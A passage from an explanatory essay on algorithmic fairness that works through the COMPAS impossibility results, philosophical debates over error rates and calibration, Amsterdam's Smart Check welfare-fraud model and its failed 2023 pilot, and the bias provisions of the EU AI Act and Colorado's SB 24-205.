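Cancelling N and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's formula.

Suppose half of one group reoffends and a fifth of another, and that the tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both. The false positive rates are then 1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 40% and 0.25 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10%. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

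| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The group with more reoffenders has more people correctly flagged as high risk, and if the tool is equally reliable for both groups, it also has more people wrongly flagged. Because fewer people in that group do not reoffend, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

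We can use the formula to estimate how much of the gap in Broward was unavoidable. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%. If it had achieved these figures for both races, the false positive rates would have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The gap would have been about 16 points instead of the actual 21.

Northpointe could have equalised false positive rates while keeping predictive values equal, but only by widening the gap in false negative rates. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have had to rate around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended as low risk, instead of 28%.

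She also calculates what unequal errors cost defendants. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in punishment between Black and white people who do not reoffend is

extra penalty × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

If the rating added 30 days in jail, for example, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend (30 × 0.214).

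### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's formula applies once someone has chosen a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, treated as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
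- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly. The reason takes only a little algebra. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

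py + (1 − p)x = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Prediction must then be perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who reoffends and 0 for everyone else.

If the base rates are equal, a county can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, although that score would be useless. More informative scores may or may not meet the conditions.

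The formula for flags has a further exception, though no criminal risk score comes close to it. A tool that never flagged anyone wrongly would have a predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it missed some reoffenders.

Neither proof depends on software, so a judge who estimates risk by intuition faces the same conflict. Outsiders will find it harder to detect because judges seldom write down a probability.

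### Hellman on error rates

The theorem does not determine which measure to give up. Hellman argues that predictive value is about what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is about how the judge should treat him. She therefore looks at how a system balances the harm of detaining someone who would not reoffend against the harm of releasing someone who would. One sign is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In Broward it was 45/28 = 1.6 for Black defendants and 23/48 = 0.5 for white defendants, so COMPAS erred towards caution with Black defendants and leniency with white defendants.

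In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness altogether. One difficulty is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,638 Black residents, all of them harmless and all rated low risk. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped to 805/3,433, or 23%, the same as the rate for white defendants. Yet the 805 people wrongly rated higher risk would have been no better off, and the police would have treated Black residents worse.

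This objection is decisive against anyone who thinks equal error rates are sufficient for fairness. It is weaker against Hellman, who regards an unequal ratio as evidence of unfairness, not proof. On her view, the Broward figures are a reason to investigate further. An investigation could check whether the score is less accurate for Black defendants, which the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider unfair if the developer could reasonably improve that accuracy. The score seems to have been about equally accurate for both groups. When ProPublica tested how well COMPAS ranked defendants by risk, the results were 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white ones.

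### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden reviews eleven statistical measures in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) and concludes that only calibration could be necessary for fairness. His argument uses an imaginary case. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No algorithm could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Here is a version with 20 people in each room:

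| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Expected heads | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

The rooms have equal base rates but differ on every other measure in the table. Since the algorithm treats nobody unfairly, Hedden concludes that these differences are not unfair in themselves.

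*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), the summary of a paper written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, argues that Hedden's example does not carry over to ordinary predictions about people, because people differ from coins in a way that matters morally. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas COMPAS, like Svea's credit score, rates a person by what happened to others. The difference is real, but a defender of equal error rates still has to explain why predicting from other people's records would make such rates necessary.

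A more practical problem is that even a very crude score can be calibrated. A score that gave every Black defendant 51% and every white defendant 39% would be calibrated by race in Broward, but with a cutoff of 50% it would flag every Black defendant and no white ones. This weakens Northpointe's defence. Hedden can accept it, since he argues only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, not that it is enough.

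The philosopher Lily Hu adds that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. For example, of the people COMPAS rated high risk, about 61% of the men reoffended within two years, but only 48% of the women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it. A woman there could therefore have the same score as a man but a considerably lower risk.

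### One threshold for everyone

The computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel shift attention from the score to the decision. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, a notice of two talks by Goel, he argues that it is often preferable to treat people who pose similar risks alike. A simple calculation supports this. If detaining a defendant does harm D and a new offence does harm H, a judge who wants to minimise total harm should detain anyone whose risk r satisfies

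rH > D, or r > D/H.

If an offence is twice as harmful as detention, the threshold is 50%. If neither harm depends on race, the threshold should not either. Equalising the false positive rates in Broward would probably require a higher threshold for Black defendants. That would be direct discrimination, like the hypothetical bank's lower threshold for group B. Goel also warns that equalising error rates can hurt the groups it is meant to protect, for instance if the resulting additional crimes happen mostly in Black neighbourhoods.

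This rule resembles individual fairness in that it treats people as similar if their risk is similar, and it depends just as heavily on how that similarity is measured. If the score leaves out information that would identify low-risk Black defendants, a single threshold will detain people who should go free. Goel himself warns that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions.

Another weakness is the assumption that detention harms everyone equally. One defendant may lose his job after a week in jail while another is barely affected, and detention may do more damage in a neighbourhood where many parents are already in prison. Corbett-Davies and Goel's own reasoning implies that greater harm from detention justifies a higher threshold. They could answer that a judge should consider each defendant's job and family directly and ignore race, which seems right where the court has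 that information.

### The injustice behind the base rates

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, thinks this debate starts too late. He and Hu argued in 2018 that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorem applies once a court has decided to detain people by predicted risk, in a society where the groups' recorded base rates differ. If segregation, poverty and policing have produced part of that difference, the court's decisions will reproduce some of the injustice whichever fairness measure the score satisfies. Green would therefore try to reduce the inequality or make a high score less harmful.

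Courts can change what a high score leads to. Chouldechova notes that the US federal courts use another risk score to decide who needs more support after a conviction. If a high score brings help with housing and addiction, false positives are people who got help they did not need, and the main concern becomes the people who needed help but were missed because the score wrongly rated them low risk.

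However, judges have to decide bail cases while segregation persists. Dropping the software would not remove the conflict between the two definitions, which also affects human predictions, and Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical predictions tended to be more accurate than professional judgement. COMPAS is a weak example of that advantage, because in another study people with no expertise in criminal justice predicted about as well as it did. Green's argument is more persuasive as a reason to detain fewer people than as advice on whom to detain.

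### Nearly equal may be possible

Both results concern exact equality, which few courts or companies would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed predictive value and both error rates to differ between groups by a few percentage points and counted the mathematically possible combinations. They found many when each measure could differ by up to five points, as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

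Broward's base rates differ by 12 points, so a solution should exist there. The formula allows these rates, for example:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 65% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 28.5% | 23.8% |

The figures for white defendants are close to the real ones, but COMPAS would have to miss half of the Black defendants who were rearrested, up from 28%. To do that, Northpointe would probably have to set a higher cutoff for Black defendants, which Corbett-Davies and Goel oppose. Five percentage points is still about 90 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested.

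This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of it. The closer a score comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the base rates must be to equal or the predictions to perfect. A 12-point gap in base rates is close enough to equal for a tolerance of five points.

Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real datasets. When they predicted New Yorkers' travel time to work, the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points, but solutions existed if the model selected between 5% and 55% of people. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points. Solutions were easier to find when the base rates were near 50%. They are rarer for groups defined by a combination of traits, such as race and sex, because base rates tend to differ more between smaller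 groups.

These searches used the true outcomes to pick people who would satisfy the conditions. They show that a suitable selection exists, but a developer who does not yet know the outcomes may be unable to find it. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) offer more practical evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of existing models to bring selection rates, error rates and predictive values closer together, and lost little accuracy.

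Others have weakened the fairness conditions themselves instead of loosening how closely a score must meet them. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a condition that every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, this condition is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. It is an open question whether it preserves enough of calibration to satisfy someone like Hedden.

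### Rearrest is not reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated a new arrest as a new offence. But the police never solve most crimes. In 2015 they cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. They also arrest some innocent people. As with the hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness, these errors matter most if arrest records are less accurate for one group than for another.

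In the worked example above, suppose the police catch everyone who reoffends in the group with the 50% base rate, but only three-quarters of reoffenders in the other group, whatever their rating. The 120 people in the second group who were flagged and rearrested then represent 160 who actually reoffended. The real figures are:

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value for rearrest | 60% | 60% |
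| Predictive value for reoffending | 60% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate for rearrest | 40% | 10% |
| False positive rate for reoffending | 40% | 40/733 = 5% |

Northpointe's defence would fail in this case, because a flag would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica's figures would also be wrong, understating the disparity. If the police instead missed more offences in the group with the higher base rate, perhaps because witnesses there did not trust officers, the errors would be in the opposite direction.

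The evidence suggests that the police arrest Black people disproportionately for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite estimates that Black Americans make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. Applying this ratio to robbery or assault would be risky, because victims often report these crimes and the police do not usually discover them by stopping people.

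### What fairness constraints cost

Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues argued in 2017 that a court that equalises error or detention rates has to give up some public safety, because it releases some higher-risk defendants and detains some lower-risk ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think this loss is overstated, mainly because studies measure it by rearrests. They also argue that a less discriminatory model may be just as accurate, as lenders have sometimes found.

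They trained a standard model on the Broward data, then adjusted it until it rated nearly equal shares of Black defendants and others high risk. Finally, they compared both versions with two-year records of who had reoffended, which again meant rearrest. The article uses "false positive" inconsistently, but its discussion of costs implies these results:

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
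|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly rated high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Black defendants wrongly rated low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly rated high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Others wrongly rated low risk | 124 | 171 |

Total errors rose from 321 to 424, which looks like a substantial loss of accuracy. Wrong high-risk ratings almost disappeared, probably because the adjusted model rated hardly anyone high-risk. This makes the shares equal but gives a judge little information.

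Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the 143 additional Black defendants wrongly rated low risk were not all violent criminals. Some may have been rearrested for possessing drugs, or because they lived where the police make more arrests. A judge mainly wants to know whether a defendant will commit a violent crime, and a model can become worse at predicting rearrest without becoming worse at predicting violent crime. This is a good objection to estimating the harm to public safety directly from such a table.

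Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and argue that a constraint can correct the bias in arrest data, so that accuracy about real offending need not fall. That is possible only if the constraint changes the right people's ratings by roughly the right amount. Rating equal shares of both groups as high risk would be the right correction if the groups actually reoffended at equal rates. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Without such data, neither they nor their opponents can show how much accuracy the constraint sacrifices, if any. Confidential surveys that ask people about their own offences could help, as they have with drug use, but people are presumably less willing to admit to a robbery.

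## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: corrected in testing, biased in the pilot

Over six years, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Officials had used an algorithm to pick out risky claims, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax office had unlawfully treated nationality as an indicator of risk. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for detecting welfare fraud.

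Amsterdam once scored welfare applicants with a "Fraud Scorecard" that used sex, education, neighbourhood and parenthood. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model intended to select applications for investigation without disadvantaging any group.

### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from a city official.

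The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, flag fewer people and find a higher share of real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. A flag would not automatically lead to rejection. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes three further steps: one employee checks whether the flag is justified, a second investigates, and a third decides on the application.

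The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. In its simplest form,

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

where p is the score, b is a starting value and each f is a curve learned from past cases. Suppose the starting value is −0.3, and an applicant gets +0.4 for having received benefits before, +0.3 for having several addresses on file and −0.1 for her assets. The total is 0.3, which corresponds to a score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged anyone above 0.56, so it would flag her, and staff could see exactly which inputs were responsible.

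The 15 inputs covered things like earlier benefits, income, assets and housing. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. But being able to read the formula is not enough to tell whether an input is a proxy. Staff could see that having several addresses raised the score, but they would need data on nationality to find out whether migrants had more addresses.

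The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of the journalists' methods, shows two weaknesses in these records. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

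### The fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures under the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share of the group flagged) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of the whole group) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
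| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, which is one minus the predictive value, because flags on them were more likely to be mistaken.

The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the applicant, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

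The false positive share was also easier to calculate, because the city only had to investigate the people whom the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also have had to investigate people the model did not flag, to find out how many of them had made no mistake.

However, an equal false positive share does not protect innocent people in each group equally. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have flagged 14/53 = 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, but 14/40 = 35% of the non-Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant with a correct form could reasonably object, even though the city's measure would show no gap.

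### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

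The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations seldom do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. A standard formula, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed in 2012, gives each combination of group g and outcome y the weight

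w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In an invented set of 1,000 investigations, the weights are:

| Nationality | Outcome | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Worth investigating | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western | Not worth investigating | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
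| Non-Western | Worth investigating | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western | Not worth investigating | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western ones were worth investigating; after weighting, both figures were 50%. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, although it may have used a different formula.

Reweighting can change the scores even when nationality is not an input. Suppose the only input is whether someone has several addresses on file, which is true of 150 of the 600 Western cases and 300 of the 400 non-Western ones, and is unrelated to errors within each group. Of the 450 people with several addresses, 0.4 × 150 + 0.65 × 300 = 255 were worth investigating, or 57%. That is just above Smart Check's threshold, so the model would flag three-quarters of the non-Western group and a quarter of the Western one. With the weights,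 the figure drops to 50%, the same as for people with one address. The input loses its influence because it was only a proxy for nationality, whereas an input that predicted errors within each group would keep its influence.

Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on why the original shares differed. If caseworkers had labelled non-Western applicants too readily, the weights help correct for that. If those applicants really made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms are in Dutch, the weights make the model underestimate how often they make mistakes.

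In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. The city's internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the disparity grew for full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. When base rates differ, the measures cannot all be equal, but reducing one gap does not always widen another, so Lighthouse overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

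### The 2023 pilot

The city then tried Smart Check on real applicants in the spring and summer of 2023. It ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias changed direction:

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, in testing | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
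| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the city had built it to flag fewer. It was hardly any better at finding applications with real errors.

Accounts of the pilot contradict each other. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the official evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the model appeared to perform better. Pulitzer Center says that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model had replaced the caseworkers' check, so no direct comparison was possible. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they published the counts behind it. The accounts differ less on bias, since the official evaluation described its own bias analysis as inconclusive.

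In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. He said it would have been hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The project manager, Paul de Koning, was more cautious, saying the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

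### Why the results changed

The rise in flags is easier to explain than the change in bias. A model trained on records in which half the cases are worth investigating will give scores that are too high for a population in which few are. If only the base rate differs, we can convert a score as follows:

real odds = odds from the score × (real base odds / training base odds).

A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. If the real base rate was 7% and the training rate 50%, the real odds were 1.27 × (0.07/0.93) / (0.50/0.50) = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. This is a rough estimate because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, but it suggests that someone just above the threshold was unlikely to have made a serious error. To flag only people with a real probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher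 threshold would have solved this problem, but says that the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

One possibility is that the applicants had changed. The test used applications from the second year of the pandemic, and the people who lost their incomes then may have differed from those who applied in 2023. If more women with several addresses applied in 2023, for instance, the same formula would wrongly flag more women. The city could check this by comparing the inputs from the two periods, but the published results include only totals by group, which are not enough to check it.

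The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men, a gap of about 22%. The Z statistic used to test the Facebook adverts would be 1.4, below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the gap could easily be noise. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 195 women and 160 men, Z would be 2.1 for the same relative gap. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should always test for chance in this way, because small groups often produce false alarms. He also proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit can detect with groups of a given size. With 800 men and 800 women and an error rate of about 10%, that gap would be about three percentage points.

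Chance could also have affected the first test, so the reversal may partly reflect random variation in both results. Chance is less likely to explain why non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in that test, unless the test included very few of them.

The people who decided which flags were wrong may have been biased too. If investigators find fault more readily with foreign applicants, fewer flags on those applicants will count as mistakes, and the model will seem biased against Dutch applicants. This explanation would also cast doubt on the finding that caseworkers were biased against Dutch nationals. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council, acknowledges that studies had found discrimination and racism in the city's organisation, though officials did not yet know whether this included the welfare department.

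### Outcomes known only for people under investigation

The training records had a further weakness: they contained outcomes only for people whom someone had chosen to investigate. A model trained on them learns

P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1) instead of P(Y = 1 | X = x),

where Y = 1 means that the application contains an error, X stands for the inputs and S = 1 means that someone investigated. The two can differ a great deal if staff choose cases for reasons that the inputs do not capture, such as an applicant's manner at the counter.

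In an invented city, two equally large groups make errors equally often, but caseworkers are more suspicious of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with errors | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 100 | 300 |
| Errors found | 60 | 90 |
| Errors found per investigation | 60% | 30% |
| Errors found per applicant | 6% | 9% |

Caseworkers investigate people in group A only when the evidence is strong, so they usually find an error. A model trained on the investigations will therefore wrongly treat A as the riskier group, the opposite of the caseworkers' bias. If the developers instead used all 2,000 applicants and counted every uninvestigated application as correct, the model would wrongly treat B as riskier and copy the caseworkers' bias.

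This fits Amsterdam's first results well. The caseworkers had wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, and the model trained on their investigations wrongly flagged more men and foreigners. The results do not prove that this happened, since men and foreigners may also have made more errors.

It explains the pilot less well, because the city had tested the model on recent applications as well as on past investigations. But if staff in that test re-investigated only the people the first version flagged, they had no reliable outcomes for people whom only the reweighted version would flag. The city might then have missed mistakes that became visible once the reweighted version was in use.

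### Feedback loops

If the city had kept using Smart Check and retrained it on the new investigations, the model's errors could have reinforced themselves. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two groups, A and B, contain errors, and the city carries out 60 investigations in A and 40 in B. It finds six errors in A and four in B. If it divides the next 100 investigations in proportion to the errors found, A gets 60 again and the imbalance remains. If the city concentrates on the group with more errors, for instance by squaring the counts before dividing, A's share of investigations rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

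The city could avoid this loop by counting errors per investigation, a rate that would be 10% in both groups. A different loop would be harder to avoid. If the model wrongly gives some applicants low scores, nobody investigates them, and the next version has no data to correct the mistake.

In its advice *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that assesses algorithms, recommends investigating some people at random to break such loops. Random checks also treat everyone alike, much like the airport scans that Schauer defends, but they are intrusive. If the city had picked 80 of the pilot's applicants at random and 3% to 7% had made serious errors, it would have found between two and six cases and investigated more than 70 people who had made no serious errors. So few cases are not enough to estimate error rates by sex or nationality, so the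 city would have had to repeat the random checks for years.

### Disagreement about the experiment

De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that stopping was also a decision, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

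The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had opposed the project from the start. After the city presented its plans in late 2021, the council objected to inputs such as age, and the city removed them and used fewer inputs overall. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that running everybody's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, accepts that the existing process discriminated too, and says the council had always pointed this out.

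Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model corrected for nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly. If the city fixed that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in particular postcodes. Each subgroup is smaller than the last, so bias becomes harder to detect. Berkers replied that the same is true of caseworkers. De Zwart would rather have an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

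The defenders are right that a biased model should be compared with the process it replaces. But their argument supports publishing and correcting the caseworkers' errors at least as much as it supports the model. The pilot did not show that Smart Check was better than the caseworkers, and software can repeat one mistake across every application in the city. The council's objection about proportionality concerns how closely a city may examine people who ask for help, so it would apply even to a perfectly fair model, and further testing could not have answered it.

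Other sources support the objection. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes that risk profiling in areas such as social security has systematically led to human rights violations. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

### Bias tests and privacy law

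To calculate error rates by group, a city needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of all personal data, and bars organisations from processing special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so they are easier to use.

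Amsterdam's draft letter to the council says that the city does not ask welfare applicants about their religion or origin, or record this information. This prevents staff from using it to discriminate, but it also limits any test for discrimination. The city tested by nationality and, according to the Algorithm Register, country of birth. A Dutch citizen born in Amsterdam to Surinamese parents would count as Dutch in both tests. In the childcare benefits scandal, many of the parents whom officials wrongly accused were the children of migrants, so these tests could have missed a similar bias.

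Privacy law also prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records, so they sent their code to city officials, who ran it and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. Other governments could copy it, but outsiders have to trust the officials who run the code. Amsterdam also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could not recreate the original split between training and test data.

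### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. A system like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the organisation that develops it or has it developed) to document its design choices and the origin of its training, validation and test data. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people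 the system is intended to be used on. That could have been a problem for Smart Check, because its training data came from investigations and not from ordinary applicants.

The article originally also contained an exception to the GDPR's ban on special categories. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analyses that version, which let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new article. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, these providers may use special categories of data only as far as strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises the main conditions:

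- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit any reuse of the data.
- The organisation protects the data with state-of-the-art security.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The new article also extends the exception to other AI systems and models, and to deployers, meaning the organisations that use them. A city that bought its software could therefore test it for ethnic bias. But the exception does not require a city to collect data on ethnicity, and applicants may not want to give it to an office that investigates fraud.

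The exception is already in force, but the duties in Article 10 do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for high-risk AI built into the regulated products listed in Annex I begin on 2 August 2028. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

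Even when it applies, Article 10 will not specify which fairness measure a city should use or how large a gap is acceptable. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination. *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) concludes that the act's technical requirements can only support existing discrimination law. A welfare applicant who thinks a model has treated her unfairly would therefore still have to rely on that law, and a court applying it could reject the city's chosen measure.

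## Colorado's law: an attempt to write a definition

The EU's AI Act requires companies to look for bias but leaves the definition of discrimination to other laws. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law, SB 24-205, with its own definition. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" when AI played a part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The state postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower law that contains no such definition.

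### The definition clause by clause

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours a person or group on the basis of a protected characteristic.

The words "results in" mean that a system's effect can count as discrimination even if the developer didn't intend it. "Treatment or impact" covers both direct and indirect discrimination. The characteristic can be "actual or perceived", so a hiring model that misclassified an applicant called Robin as a woman and gave him a lower score for that reason could discriminate by sex, even though he is a man.

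The most important word in the definition is "unlawful". The act does not specify which differences are unlawful, so other laws have to determine that. The definition contains no fairness measure or maximum gap between groups. A fire brigade's justified height rule, for instance, would probably fall outside the definition even if software applied it.

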